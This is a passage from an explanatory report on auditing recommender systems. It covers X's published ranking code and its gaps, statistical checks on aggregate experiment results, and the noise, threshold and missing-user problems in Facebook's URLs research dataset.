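| Grok's prompts, the model itself and the program that stores its labels | III | How does Grok label a post? |
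| Definitions of Grok's labels, including political leaning | IV | Which labels exist, and what do they mean? |
| The ID numbers of Grok's topic categories | III | Which topic does each score refer to? |
| The source of the table of evergreen posts | IV | What makes a post "evergreen"? |
| The process that fills the index of evergreen videos | III | Which videos can X retrieve regardless of age? |
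| The source of the gold, gray and legacy checkmarks | IV | How does X assign them? |
| The video product behind the carousel | IV | How does X find, filter and rank the videos? |
| Production values of the 30 ranking weights | II | Which reactions does X reward? |
| Production settings of the switches for Grok's labels, Phoenix, evergreen posts and logging | II | Which of these components run at all? |

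The number of dead ends depends on how the auditor groups the gaps, since all 30 ranking weights count as one. The total would therefore be a poor way to compare different companies' releases. The list is more useful as a set of precise requests that researchers could make to X directly or under European law.

X could easily close some of the gaps by supplying the ranking weights and switch settings in a short file, which would reveal nothing about individual users. The gaps around Grok are harder to close. Nothing in the release defines "spam", "slop" or "low quality", and publishing Grok's prompts and parameters would only partly help, because Grok may label the same post differently when an auditor runs it again. X labels each post once and stores the result, so auditors would also need the stored labels to check past decisions.

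A component that appears in the code may have no influence on the feed. Grok's labels include one for a post's political leaning, such as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes it as a metric that does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no released filter, scoring factor or model input that uses it. However, the system can log how many posts of each leaning it served, along with the viewer's ID. This logging is off by default, but if X has turned it on, unreleased programs could be using the records.

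The 2023 release had already caused alarm of this kind when readers found labels such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_republican", though the technologist Anil Dash told Fortune (2023) that the explanation was probably boring. To tell whether such a label matters, an auditor has to trace what uses it and then find out what the unreleased parts do with it.

### Code that no longer runs

When X rebuilt the For You feed in 2025, it left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. The feed now has a single top-level pipeline, and no path from it leads to the old ones. Their files refer to 36 settings that the 2025 code no longer defines. Bekavac and Mayer found all 36, with their names and default values, in the July 2023 version.

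Someone who skipped the reachability check could easily report these as 36 secret settings, and might also describe them as current, when X had published all of them and the 2025 feed no longer uses them. Bekavac and Mayer write that their own audit would have produced false findings of this kind without the check. One of the settings let posts by verified authors reach strangers without the usual requirement that somebody in the stranger's network had liked the post or followed the author. Others belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links.

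The code released in March 2023 multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Those boosts were gone by 2025, and the checkmark is now one of the inputs to Navi, which may raise or lower a post's score because of it. Readers can therefore no longer tell from the code roughly how much the checkmark is worth, only that it might matter. To find out, Bekavac and Mayer propose asking X for the scores of matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off.

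Code that is unreachable from the feed may still serve something else. For example, a 2023 service that puts posts by authors with blue checkmarks first is still connected to X's push notifications in the released code. The check also covers only the connections that X has published, so it will wrongly mark an old pipeline as dead if an unreleased program uses it.

### What hidden ranking weights conceal

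All 30 ranking weights in the original repository default to 0.0. X can't be using those values, because they would give every post a base score of zero. The code sets limits for each weight, but they are far too wide to be informative. X can set 22 of the weights anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000, so the limits don't show whether those reactions help or harm a post.

Suppose a model predicts that a viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 0.04 and 0.03.

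| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts the same as a like | Score if a reply counts 27 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85 |

With equal weights, A scores much higher than B, but with the higher weight for replies, B has more than twice A's score. Raising that weight shifts the ranking from posts that people like towards posts that people answer, including those they answer in anger.

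The order changes when a reply counts more than three times as much as a like, so a reader doesn't need the exact weights to know which of these two posts ranks higher. A company that considers its exact values too sensitive to publish could give ranges, such as "a reply counts between 10 and 50 times as much as a like", and readers could still work out many of the consequences.

The figure of 27 comes from a README that accompanied the 2023 release. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the values as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes or 13.5 retweets. An early analysis for CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, mistakenly gave the figure as 27 retweets, and news reports were still repeating the error in 2026.

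Even correct weights go out of date. Soon after the 2023 release, the Knight Institute at Columbia University pointed out that Twitter had already changed the file once. The institute added that its own table of the weights would be useful only as long as Twitter kept the published file current.

### The 2026 repository

On January 10, 2026, X's owner Elon Musk promised to release all the code that determines which posts and advertisements people see. He also promised to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed (PPC Land, 2026). The new repository opened ten days later. Paul reported in *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license* that it had about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines, which made it about a sixtieth the size of the old one.

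The code is small partly because its design is different. The rewritten system relies for most decisions on Phoenix, a neural network with the same kind of architecture as Grok. Phoenix uses what a person has liked, replied to and shared to predict how they will react to each new post. X (2026) wrote in a README dated May 15, preserved in a public copy of the repository, that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The remaining code is easier to read than the old code, but it determines less of what people see.

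In January, X left out the ranking weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The May README gives the formula, a weighted sum over 15 predicted reactions, but not the values of the weights. It indicates that likes and shares count in a post's favour, while blocks, mutes and reports count against it. The May update added code for placing advertisements and classifying content, along with a small trained version of Phoenix that people can run on their own computers.

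The repository's most important update came on August 13. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), it included a configuration file with the ranking weights used in production, and copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it. X also released the code for the filters that limit a post's visibility. A report on Slashdot put the enlarged codebase at roughly 10 to 15 times its previous size.

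X has kept changing the weights since then. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary by a user named Mick on the early December release, reports that the weight for a predicted "not interested" response went from −43.2 in August to −55.72. A like now has a weight of 0.708, so one such response cancels nearly 79 likes. Copying a link has a weight of 20, about 28 times that of a like, down from the 40 times reported in August. These figures come from one user's reading of the code, but anyone can check them against the repository.

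Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the new repository, partly because X's help pages still refer to the old one. Their finding that all the ranking weights default to zero and their count of 13 dead-ends therefore apply to the 2025 code, not to the code X has published since August 2026. The new code also has gaps. Mick found that X now labels posts that fish for replies and, by its own description, ignores the predicted replies to such posts when it ranks them. The public code omits the last switch in that mechanism, so Mick could only guess that it was on. Bekavac and Mayer call this kind of gap a Class II dead-end.

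### What the small model can show

The trained model in the May update is tiny, with two layers and 256 numbers to represent each user or post. The whole package takes up about 3 gigabytes. A single script finds candidate posts and then ranks them, which X says is the same order the live system follows.

Running the published code is still useful because it shows that the code works, what information the model needs and what form its predictions take. It also lets outsiders test some of X's claims about the design. For example, X writes that a post's score does not depend on which other posts the model scores at the same time. Anyone can check this by scoring a post alone, then in a batch with others, and comparing the results. A tester can also change one part of an invented user's history and see which predictions change.

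But the results show only how the small model behaves. The production version has different parameters, and the README does not give its size or identify the data X used to train either model. If the small model gives lower scores to posts in a particular language, the live model might do the same, or the small one might have learned less about that language. Someone running the small model also lacks the records of real users and the millions of new posts the live system chooses from.

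With the May release alone, a tester could get predictions but not combine them as X does, because the weights were missing. The August release supplied the weights, and Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that people could run parts of the scoring and ranking system outside X. The output is still not a copy of the live ranking, because large weights magnify small errors in prediction. In the earlier example, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and post B scored 0.85 to post A's 0.37. Suppose a small model underestimates the chance of a reply to B by 1.8 percentage points, putting it at 0.012 instead of 0.03. B's score then falls to 0.04 + 27 × 0.012 = 0.364, and A ranks first.

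### X's case and the researchers' criticism

X argues that publication lets people judge the feed for themselves. When Twitter released its code in 2023, Musk wrote that anyone interested could work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the feed would probably show. After the January 2026 release, he conceded that the algorithm was "dumb" and needed massive improvements, but said that people could at least watch X work on it, and that no other social media company allowed this. Engadget agreed that X was the only major social network to publish parts of its recommender.

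X gave a more specific aim for the August release, saying it wanted people to be able to find out whether a platform was limiting their reach, whether the system was fair and why they saw particular posts (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). It also introduced a tool that shows users which labels on their account or posts might reduce their visibility. Pensler reported that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said the company wanted outsiders to audit and criticise the code.

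Researchers had been unimpressed by the January release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and that X was pretending to be transparent, since nobody could use the code for a real audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data may give biased results whatever the rest of the code does.

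X has since answered part of this criticism. Its small model partly meets Lazzaroni's objection, and its August release included the weights that it had withheld for security reasons only seven months earlier. Either the danger was smaller than X had thought or X decided that openness was worth the risk. People do study the code for ways to gain reach, and Mick's commentary is largely advice on how to do so. The labels for posts written to attract replies suggest that X can respond to at least some gaming by changing the system instead of hiding the weights.

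The requests for the full model and the training data are harder to meet, partly because publishing either could expose users' records. Thickstun also said that as X hands more decisions to neural networks, even its own engineers become unable to understand them. Releasing code cannot solve this problem. Publishing every parameter of Phoenix would let researchers run it and measure its behavior, but they could not read the reasons for a ranking the way they could read the fourfold boost for checkmarks in 2023.

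Bekavac and Mayer found too little in the 2025 release to establish what X's recommender does, but enough to know which questions to ask. For example, experiments on the live feed can detect a political skew, and a reader of the code can then list the components that might cause it. On this evidence, X's 2023 claim was wrong for the code it published then and in 2025, since nobody can predict a feed from a formula whose weights and model are missing. The claim is closer to the truth for the 2026 repository, although forecasting what a particular person will see still requires the production model's predictions.

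### Is the published code the code that runs?

Everything Bekavac and Mayer report is about the released code. Neither they nor any other outsider can tell which parts are active in production or which settings differ from their defaults. Nor can they confirm that the released code is the code in use, a doubt that Kroll and colleagues illustrated with their lottery.

The published code and the running system can differ without any intent to deceive. X supplies many settings while the system is running and can experiment by giving different groups of users different values, so there may be no single version that everyone gets. Published code also falls behind. Musk said in March 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but X made two substantive updates to the original repository over the next two and a half years. X has updated the new repository more often, but a researcher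 who wants to link a change in the feed to a change in the code still has to know when X put each version into service and can't infer this from the publication date.

In July 2026, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review. He also said X would invite third-party reviewers to check that the running system matched the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That check would address the verification problem directly, since reviewers would need access to X's servers, not just a larger repository. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Pensler reported that some researchers saw the August release early, but X did not name them, and reading code before publication does not show whether it matches what the servers run.

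X's tool for checking labels provides some evidence from the running system. A user who has posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing how the ranking system has treated their account and posts, and compare it with the published filters. A label in the file that appears nowhere in the code would show that the release was incomplete. If everything matched, the user would learn less, because X produces both the file and the code.

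Observing a feed can show that the published code doesn't fully describe the system, but it can't prove that the code does. Before scoring posts, X's 2025 code drops any that are older than 48 hours. If week-old posts regularly appeared among the ranked posts of a feed supposedly running that code, the code could not be a full description of the system. If none appeared, the feed could be running the published code or any other program with a 48-hour limit. To prove a match, X would have to let inspectors into its systems or use cryptographic methods that tie each result to a particular version of the code.

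## Checking results when only aggregate data are shared

X has published a lot of code but almost no results, while the firm in the offer study kept its ranking code private and published a table of results. In the control group, 10,000 of 100,000 people accepted an offer, compared with 10,600 of 100,000 in the treated group. Readers can use these four numbers to check the firm's arithmetic, its margin of error and, to some extent, whether users are missing from the data. The numbers aren't enough to show that the recommender caused the difference.

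### Recomputing the effect

To judge how far chance could have moved the published effect of 0.6 percentage points, a reader needs its standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, from groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the formula is

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Using the firm's numbers, the standard error of the difference is √[0.106 × 0.894/100,000 + 0.100 × 0.900/100,000] = 0.00136, or 0.136 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated 0.6-point difference, from 0.33 to 0.87 points. If the recommender had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about one in 100,000 experiments.

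A reader can compare this interval with the one in the paper. A reported interval of 0.5 to 0.7 would mean that the firm had used information that isn't in the table, such as each user's past purchases, or had made a mistake. A much wider interval would suggest that the firm knew of a reason why its 200,000 users provided less information than 200,000 separate people would.

The calculation works only because each person either accepted an offer or didn't, so the rate alone determines how much the outcomes vary. If the firm had measured spending, the reader would also need the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual amounts are spread. An average of 10 euros could mean that everyone spent 10 euros, or that one person in a hundred spent 1,000 and the rest spent nothing.

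### Testing the group sizes

If the firm assigned each user by the equivalent of a coin flip, the two groups should be nearly the same size. Suppose the table had instead listed 100,000 people in the control group and 98,000 in the treated group. With equal odds, the expected size of each group is 99,000, and a chi-square test measures how far the actual sizes depart from that:

χ² = (100,000 − 99,000)²/99,000 + (98,000 − 99,000)²/99,000 = 20.2

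Fair assignment gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 20.2 or more about seven times in a million. Either the firm did not intend an even split, or about 2,000 people went missing from the treated group's data after assignment. For example, the new recommender might have crashed on old phones, so the app never recorded those users. If none of the missing 2,000 would have accepted an offer, their absence alone would make a true rate of 10.0% appear as 10,000/98,000 = 10.2%, an increase equal to a third of the published effect.

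The firm's actual table passes this test, but its two groups are exactly equal, at 100,000 people each. Assigning people by coin flip would typically leave each group a couple of hundred people away from that number, and would produce an exact tie in only about one in 560 experiments. The firm may have fixed the group sizes in advance or rounded them, which would matter little. It may also have trimmed the groups to equal size afterwards, in which case readers need to know whom it removed.

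### Averages that cannot occur

The GRIM test (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means) detects averages that whole-number data could not produce at the reported sample size. Suppose a paper reports a mean rating of 3.45 from 28 users who rated the recommender in whole numbers from 1 to 5. The total of their ratings must also be a whole number. A total of 96 gives a mean of 3.43 and a total of 97 gives 3.46, so 3.45 is impossible. The same reasoning applies to percentages. In a subgroup of 150 people, 15 acceptances make 10.0% and 16 make 10.7%, so the acceptance rate can't be 10.6%.

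The test is useful only for small groups. With 28 people, only 28 of every 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so the test would detect about 72% of randomly mistyped means. With 100 people or more it would detect none, so it can't reveal errors in the offer study's headline percentages, though it might reveal them in a pilot survey or a small subgroup reported in the same paper. A failed test doesn't prove misconduct. If only 20 of the 28 users answered the question, a total of 69 would give a mean of exactly 3.45.

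### What the totals hide

All these checks treat the 200,000 users as separate cases, and the table does not show whether they were. Suppose the firm assigned whole local branches to one version of the app or the other, with 100 users in each branch. Customers of the same branch tend to behave alike because they see the same shops and local advertising. Statisticians measure this likeness with the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if people in a cluster are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all behave identically. For clusters of m people, it multiplies the variance of the estimate (the square of the standard error) by

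1 + (m − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

With a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The standard error rises from 0.136 to 0.332 points, and the interval becomes −0.05 to 1.25, which includes zero. The 200,000 users provide about as much information as 33,600 independent ones. Any correlation above about 0.041 would put zero inside the interval, and the totals would be the same whatever the correlation.

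Exclusions can do more damage because they can create an apparent effect where none exists. If 10,000 of 100,000 treated users accept an offer and the firm then drops 5,660 who did not, the acceptance rate rises from 10% to 10,000/94,340 = 10.6%. A reader who saw both group sizes would notice the shortfall, but a firm that excludes users from both groups can hide it, even by accident. The following sequence produces exactly the table in the offer study, although the recommender has no effect.

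| | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 106,000 | 106,000 |
| Accepted an offer | 10,600 (10.0%) | 10,600 (10.0%) |
| Removed before the analysis | 6,000 at random, including 600 who had accepted | 6,000 who had accepted nothing |
| People left | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Accepted, among those left | 10,000 (10.0%) | 10,600 (10.6%) |

An honest analyst could exclude users in a way that raises the treated group's acceptance rate. The firm might decide to remove "inactive" treated users, defined as those who never opened a recommended offer. This rule can't remove anyone who accepted one. The control group has no recommended offers to open, so the analyst removes the same number of control users at random to keep the groups equal in size.

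A reader also can't try a different analysis. The table doesn't show whether the extra 600 acceptances came from all kinds of customers or only from new ones, and a reader can't break down the total to find out. Chance or a faulty assignment may have put a larger share of frequent shoppers in the treated group. An analyst could adjust for past purchases with individual-level data, but not with totals alone. Aggregates also hide outliers. If the firm had reported average spending of 10.60 euros against 10.00, a single trade customer who spent 60,000 euros could account for the whole difference.

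The firm could settle some of these doubts without releasing anyone's record. It could state how many people it assigned, how many it removed from each group, and why. It could also publish the totals for each branch, which readers could use to calculate the intra-cluster correlation. But users of a far larger table found that more totals don't always make a release easier to check.

### The Facebook URLs dataset

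In February 2020, Facebook (2020) announced a dataset for academic research on more than 38 million web links shared on its platform. Researchers could apply for access through Social Science One, an academic body set up to make company data available for study. The dataset has 634,717,588,407 rows and more than 10 trillion values, according to the *URL Shares FAQ* from Meta, Facebook's parent company. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) uses a later version to study how news spreads. That version covers about 68 million links shared between January 2017 and October 2022.

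Despite its size, the table contains only aggregate data. One row might give the number of American women aged 18 to 24 with conservative leanings who saw, clicked on and shared a particular link in January 2018. Other columns count likes, comments and emotional reactions. Facebook estimates political leaning only for US users, based on the pages they follow, and sorts them into five groups from very liberal to very conservative, plus a category for those it can't classify. Views are especially relevant to studying a recommender because, as Giglietto and Marino point out, they count everyone whose feed displayed the link, so they reflect Facebook's ranking as well as users' decisions to share.

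The totals limit analysis here as they do in the offer study. Meta's *Private environment data tables* lists a separate column for people who shared a link without clicking on it. Nobody could calculate that number without the column, because totals of 500 sharers and 800 clickers do not show how many people did both. Each count also includes a person only once, however often they shared the link. Political Data Science (2020), a blog critical of the project, objected that this hides hyperactive users, who matter a great deal in research on manipulation.

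To protect privacy, Facebook also added random noise to the counts and left out any link with fewer than about 100 public shares. Social Science One's organisers explain in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected aggregation, vetting of researchers and auditing of analyses to be enough. They accepted the noise and omissions to comply with Facebook's interpretation of privacy law.

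Researchers can query the table in Facebook's research tool but cannot download it. Under Meta's *Policy guide*, they may not give the raw data to anyone outside their agreement, but they may publish the ID numbers of the links they studied so that another approved team can assemble the same data.

### What the noise does

Subtracting one total from another can reveal what one person did. If a firm reports that 41 of a club's 60 members accepted an offer, and then reports 40 of 59 after one member leaves, everyone in the club knows that member accepted. Differential privacy prevents this by adding enough noise to each total to hide any one person's contribution. Facebook's version protects single actions. Meta describes the guarantee as plausible deniability, meaning that nobody can tell from the table whether a given person clicked on a given link.

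Giglietto and Marino give the standard deviation of the noise as 2,228 for views and 14 for shares. Views need more noise because people see many more links than they share. A row with 300 true views could easily appear as 2,500 or −1,900. The noise can also make the number of people who shared without clicking larger than the number who shared at all.

The blog Political Data Science argued that the noise harmed research without protecting anyone, since the totals were already anonymous and CrowdTangle, another Facebook tool, let people look up who had reacted to a public post. But subtracting one anonymous total from another can reveal what an individual did. The point about CrowdTangle has some merit for public reactions, but the URLs dataset also counts views and clicks, which are not public. The blog gave a hypothetical example of 3,000 likes becoming 3,890 or 136. Changes that large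 would be ordinary for views but are practically impossible for likes, because the noise added to likes has a standard deviation of only 22, according to Meta's software guide. The critics were right that noise rules out conclusions about small sets of links.

Adding rows together helps only partly, because independent noise accumulates with the square root of the number of rows. For example, a link's total views in one country outside the United States, over the 31 months of the first version, combine 3 gender categories × 7 age categories × 31 months = 651 rows. The noise in that total has a standard deviation of 2,228 × √651, or about 57,000, which is too large to measure a link with 20,000 views but negligible for one with 15 million. The noise therefore matters little in studies of large groups. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) averaged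 the political leaning of the news sites that liberals and conservatives clicked on each month, and noise added an error of only about 0.001 to those averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Correcting a regression for noise

Noise with an average of zero does not bias a sum, but it does bias a regression, the standard method for estimating how one quantity changes with another. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many more shares a link gets for each additional like. The answer is the slope of a line through the data. Noise in the like counts scatters the points sideways and flattens the line, an effect known as attenuation:

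estimated slope = true slope × signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The signal variance measures how much the true like counts differ from row to row. If their standard deviation is 44, the signal variance is 44² = 1,936. Noise with a standard deviation of 22 has a variance of 22² = 484, so the total variance is 2,420. If the true slope is 0.5, or one extra share for every two extra likes, the researcher would find a slope of 0.5 × 1,936/2,420 = 0.4.

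Facebook publishes the noise variance, so the researcher can correct the slope. The noisy like counts have a variance of 2,420. Subtracting the known noise variance of 484 leaves 1,936, so the true counts account for 80% of the variance. Dividing the estimated slope of 0.4 by 0.8 recovers the true slope of 0.5. Evans and King (2022) base their correction on this idea in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*. They adapted older methods for data with natural measurement errors and made them fast enough for very large tables.

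The correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing the slope by 0.8 also divides its standard error by about 0.8, making the standard error about 25% larger. The increase is greater when the true counts vary less.

| Standard deviation of true like counts | Part of the slope that survives the noise | Slope found without correction, if the truth is 0.50 | Approximate increase in standard error after correction |
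|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 99% | 0.495 | 1% |
| 44 | 80% | 0.40 | 25% |
| 22 | 50% | 0.25 | Twofold |
| 11 | 20% | 0.10 | Fivefold |

A researcher can compensate with more data, but halving a standard error takes about four times as many rows.

With more than one noisy predictor, Evans and King warn, noise can shrink an estimate, exaggerate it or reverse its sign. Meta's *Statistical modeling using svinfer*, a guide to the company's version of the correction software, illustrates the problem with an invented dataset. The outcome rises by 12 for each unit of the first predictor and falls by 3 for each unit of the second. The two predictors tend to rise together, and both contain noise, with variances of 4 and 1. One can calculate from these settings that an uncorrected regression on a large sample would give slopes of 3.6 for the first predictor and about +0.2 for the second. The first predictor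 is so noisy that the regression attributes part of its effect to the second, which makes the second slope positive. Subtracting the noise variances from the predictors' observed variances before solving for the slopes recovers 12 and −3.

Readers of a study based on noisy totals should therefore check that it states the noise variance and the correction used. Meta's guide says its software can't handle logarithms, ratios of predictors, categories or interactions (where one factor changes the effect of another), all of which are common in social science. Researchers who need them must use other methods or a simpler model.

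Researchers can also avoid most of the noise by keeping only popular links. Giglietto and Marino began with about 14.8 million links and removed those whose data were too noisy to reliably measure their audience's politics, which left 236,341. They then kept the 130,448 that came from news sites with a quality rating. On average, more than 15 million people had seen each of these links. Their share counts had a standard deviation of about 303,000, so noise of 14 per row hardly matters, even after adding up thousands of rows. The noise therefore barely affects the finding that each additional share was associated with about 84 additional views, but that finding applies only to extremely popular links.

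### What the cut-off leaves out

Facebook included only links with at least about 100 public shares, because some links lead to private photo albums or personal payment pages, which people normally send to only a few friends. It also added noise to the share count it used to apply this cut-off. The cut-off drew less attention than the noise in the totals, but it distorts simple percentages more, and no formula can correct for it because the table contains no data on the excluded links.

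In *Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) measured the distortion by comparing the Facebook dataset with data from the market research company Nielsen. Nielsen records every web page that a representative panel of Americans visits on desktop computers. The researchers drew 1,000 links from December 2018 that panel members had clicked on in their Facebook feeds. They classified each link by its website, counting as "fake news" any of 624 sites that earlier work had identified as fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan. These sites accounted for 2.5% of clicks in the panel and 10% in the Facebook dataset.

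They then looked up each of the 1,000 links in the Facebook dataset. Fake news links were far more likely to appear there than any other kind, presumably because their producers want people to share them publicly. An advertisement for shoes may get many clicks, but few people pass it on. A reader can use the proportion of each kind of link that appeared in the dataset to predict how the cut-off would change the panel's figures.

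| Type of link | Clicks in Nielsen's panel | Links also found in the Facebook dataset | Clicks × proportion found | As a percentage of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 84% | 2.1 | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 50% | 12.0 | 39% |
| Not news | 74% | 23% | 17.0 | 55% |

The cut-off alone would therefore raise fake news's share of clicks from 2.5% to 7%. The exact ratio is uncertain because 2.5% of 1,000 links is only about 25 links, so chance could have moved the 2.5% by a point either way. The panel also left out phones.

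Facebook's researchers then examined the full data, as Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) report in *Internal Facebook investigation appendix*. The researchers counted public shares instead of clicks and used individual links that fact-checkers had marked as false. The cut-off reduced the number of links from 16.2 billion to 38.2 million and removed about half of all public shares, but less than 1% of the shares of false links. False links therefore rose from 0.091% to 0.185% of public shares. This doubling is smaller than the fourfold difference Allen and colleagues had found, but the two analyses used different definitions. Both showed that the dataset overstates false or unreliable news.

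The cut-off also affects comparisons between countries and between years. A link needs 100 shares in a small country just as it does in India, so a story widely known in the small country may never enter the table. Changes to Facebook's feed ranking can also alter how many links reach 100 shares. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* compares monthly totals from 46 countries between 2017 and 2021 and finds nearly identical trends in places with very different politics and news. It attributes this to ranking changes that altered the chance of a link passing the cut-off everywhere at once. Sharing began to rise in mid-2019, before the pandemic, although its peak in early 2020 looks like a pandemic effect. Someone who studied a single country could easily have attributed the rise to local events.

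Allen and colleagues suggested that Facebook either drop the cut-off and rely on noise alone or publish only the website's name for rarely shared links. Political Data Science had asked in 2020 why a dataset with a mathematical guarantee of privacy also needed a cut-off. The photo albums partly explain why, since noise in the counts does not hide a private web address. But publishing only the website's name would protect the albums and still let researchers count clicks on each site.

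### The missing half of US users

Researchers knew about the noise and the cut-off from the start, but on September 10, 2021, they learned of a fault that Facebook had not documented. The US data covered only about half of Facebook's American users, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*. Facebook had accidentally left out users who hadn't engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. It said that the data for other countries did not appear to be inaccurate.

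Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino and later a co-author of *Beyond the share button*, discovered the error. Engadget reported that he compared the dataset for researchers with Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report and found that the figures did not match. Facebook had begun publishing the report, a quarterly list of the most widely seen content in American feeds, a month earlier, after a public argument over which posts were popular. Zuckerman (2021) recounts in *What content is popular on Facebook?* that a New York Times journalist had been listing the posts with the most engagement, many from the far right. A Facebook executive replied that reach figures would show a different picture but that he couldn't share them. The report made a few of those figures public.

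Facebook apologised, blamed a technical error and said the repair would take weeks. It told 47 people on a conference call that only about 30% of the researchers using the dataset relied on US data, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). Some researchers had lost months of work, and some doctoral students feared for their degrees. Cody Buntain, a researcher who had used the data, said the group should have "demanded more effort to show validity in the data", according to Smith's *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (2021).

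The missing half of users behaved differently from the rest. In the corrected data, Fraxanet and colleagues found that people without a known political leaning had three times as many views of popular news links as the politically classified groups, but about the same total of likes, comments and other active responses. Calculating responses per view from the faulty data would therefore have overstated how active Americans were on Facebook.

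Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note*, repeated their comparison after Facebook supplied the missing data. Fake news's share of clicks in the Facebook dataset was revised from 10% to 7%, which reduced the overstatement relative to Nielsen's panel from about four times to three. The cut-off alone would produce a 7% share, so Allen and colleagues became more confident that it explained the remaining bias. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which counts against some people's suspicion that the company was sabotaging research on misinformation but doesn't rule it out.

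The original research note contained a sign of the error in July 2021, about six weeks before Facebook announced it. In the note's comparison with Nielsen, the cut-off predicted 7%, but the dataset gave 10%. Nobody could fully explain the gap, though differences between phones and desktop computers seemed a possible cause. In hindsight, the missing users account for it.

### Finding a second source

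Arithmetic on the dataset alone was unlikely to reveal the missing users. If a company leaves the same people out of every row, the subtotals still add up, the noise has the documented size, and the trends look plausible. The group-size test works on the offer study because random assignment gives the expected size of each group. There are no such expected values for a dataset of what people did on Facebook, so a reader has to get them from another source.

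In its FAQ, Meta discourages comparing its data with other datasets because it knows of none that would support valid conclusions. It gives the example of CrowdTangle, which counted shares only from public pages, groups and certain profiles and would therefore underestimate the total. The warning is sound for estimating exact numbers but is poor advice for finding errors, since even a source with known gaps can show that a figure is too low. If CrowdTangle recorded 5,000 different pages sharing a link and Meta's dataset counted only 2,000 sharers, Meta's dataset would be missing some of them.

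A second source is most useful if it doesn't share the first one's faults. Nielsen collected its data without Facebook's help, so an error in Facebook's systems could not affect both sources. The Widely Viewed Content Report came from Facebook and exposed the error only because the company had prepared it separately. If the same faulty program had produced both releases, they would have matched. After Facebook corrected the dataset, other researchers could use it as a second source on an experiment run with Meta's cooperation.

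In the offer study, the shops that honour the offers keep their own sales records, which could provide a second source. The firm's table contains 10,000 + 10,600 = 20,600 people who accepted. Suppose the firm had removed users from both groups in the way described earlier, and that everyone who accepted an offer used it. The shops' records would then include 21,200 customers who used offers, because they would still include the 600 removed control users who had accepted. They would not include the 6,000 removed treated users, who accepted nothing. A reader who found the 600 extra customers could ask the firm whom it had removed and why.

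## Testing the live system without the company's help

The shops' sales records can expose a fault in the offer study's table only because the firm published the table. Researchers can also ignore what a company has released and test the system its customers use. They compare the system's inputs with its outputs, so they need neither the code nor the model parameters.

### Four ways to test from outside

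| Method | What it can establish | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts, run by a program | Whether the system treats two accounts differently when they differ in one respect, such as whom they follow | Programming and computing, but no participants to pay | No real person behaves like the script; the company may detect and close the accounts |
| Data donated by users | What real people followed, posted or received, including on their phones | Recruitment, consent and secure storage | Donors select themselves; a downloaded file contains only what the company chooses to supply |
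| Browser extensions | What a feed displayed or, if the extension re-orders posts, how a different ranking affects people | Custom software, servers and paid participants | Usually works only on computers; many people won't install it; a redesign of the website can break it |
| A setting the platform offers | How the whole algorithm affects people, compared with the alternative setting | Often thousands of paid participants | The company may offer no such setting, or remove it; participants drift back to their old one |

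Terms of service commonly forbid fake accounts and automated copying, so a company can shut down a test that relies on either. It has much less reason to object when users change a setting that everyone has.

Scripted accounts allow a closely controlled comparison, but a script that watches only one party's videos shows how one-sided recommendations can become, which may differ from what ordinary viewers see. Because these accounts have no opinions, they also can't show whether recommendations change people's views. Researchers have used such bots on YouTube, and *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) lists that work among several studies that found little evidence of "filter bubbles".

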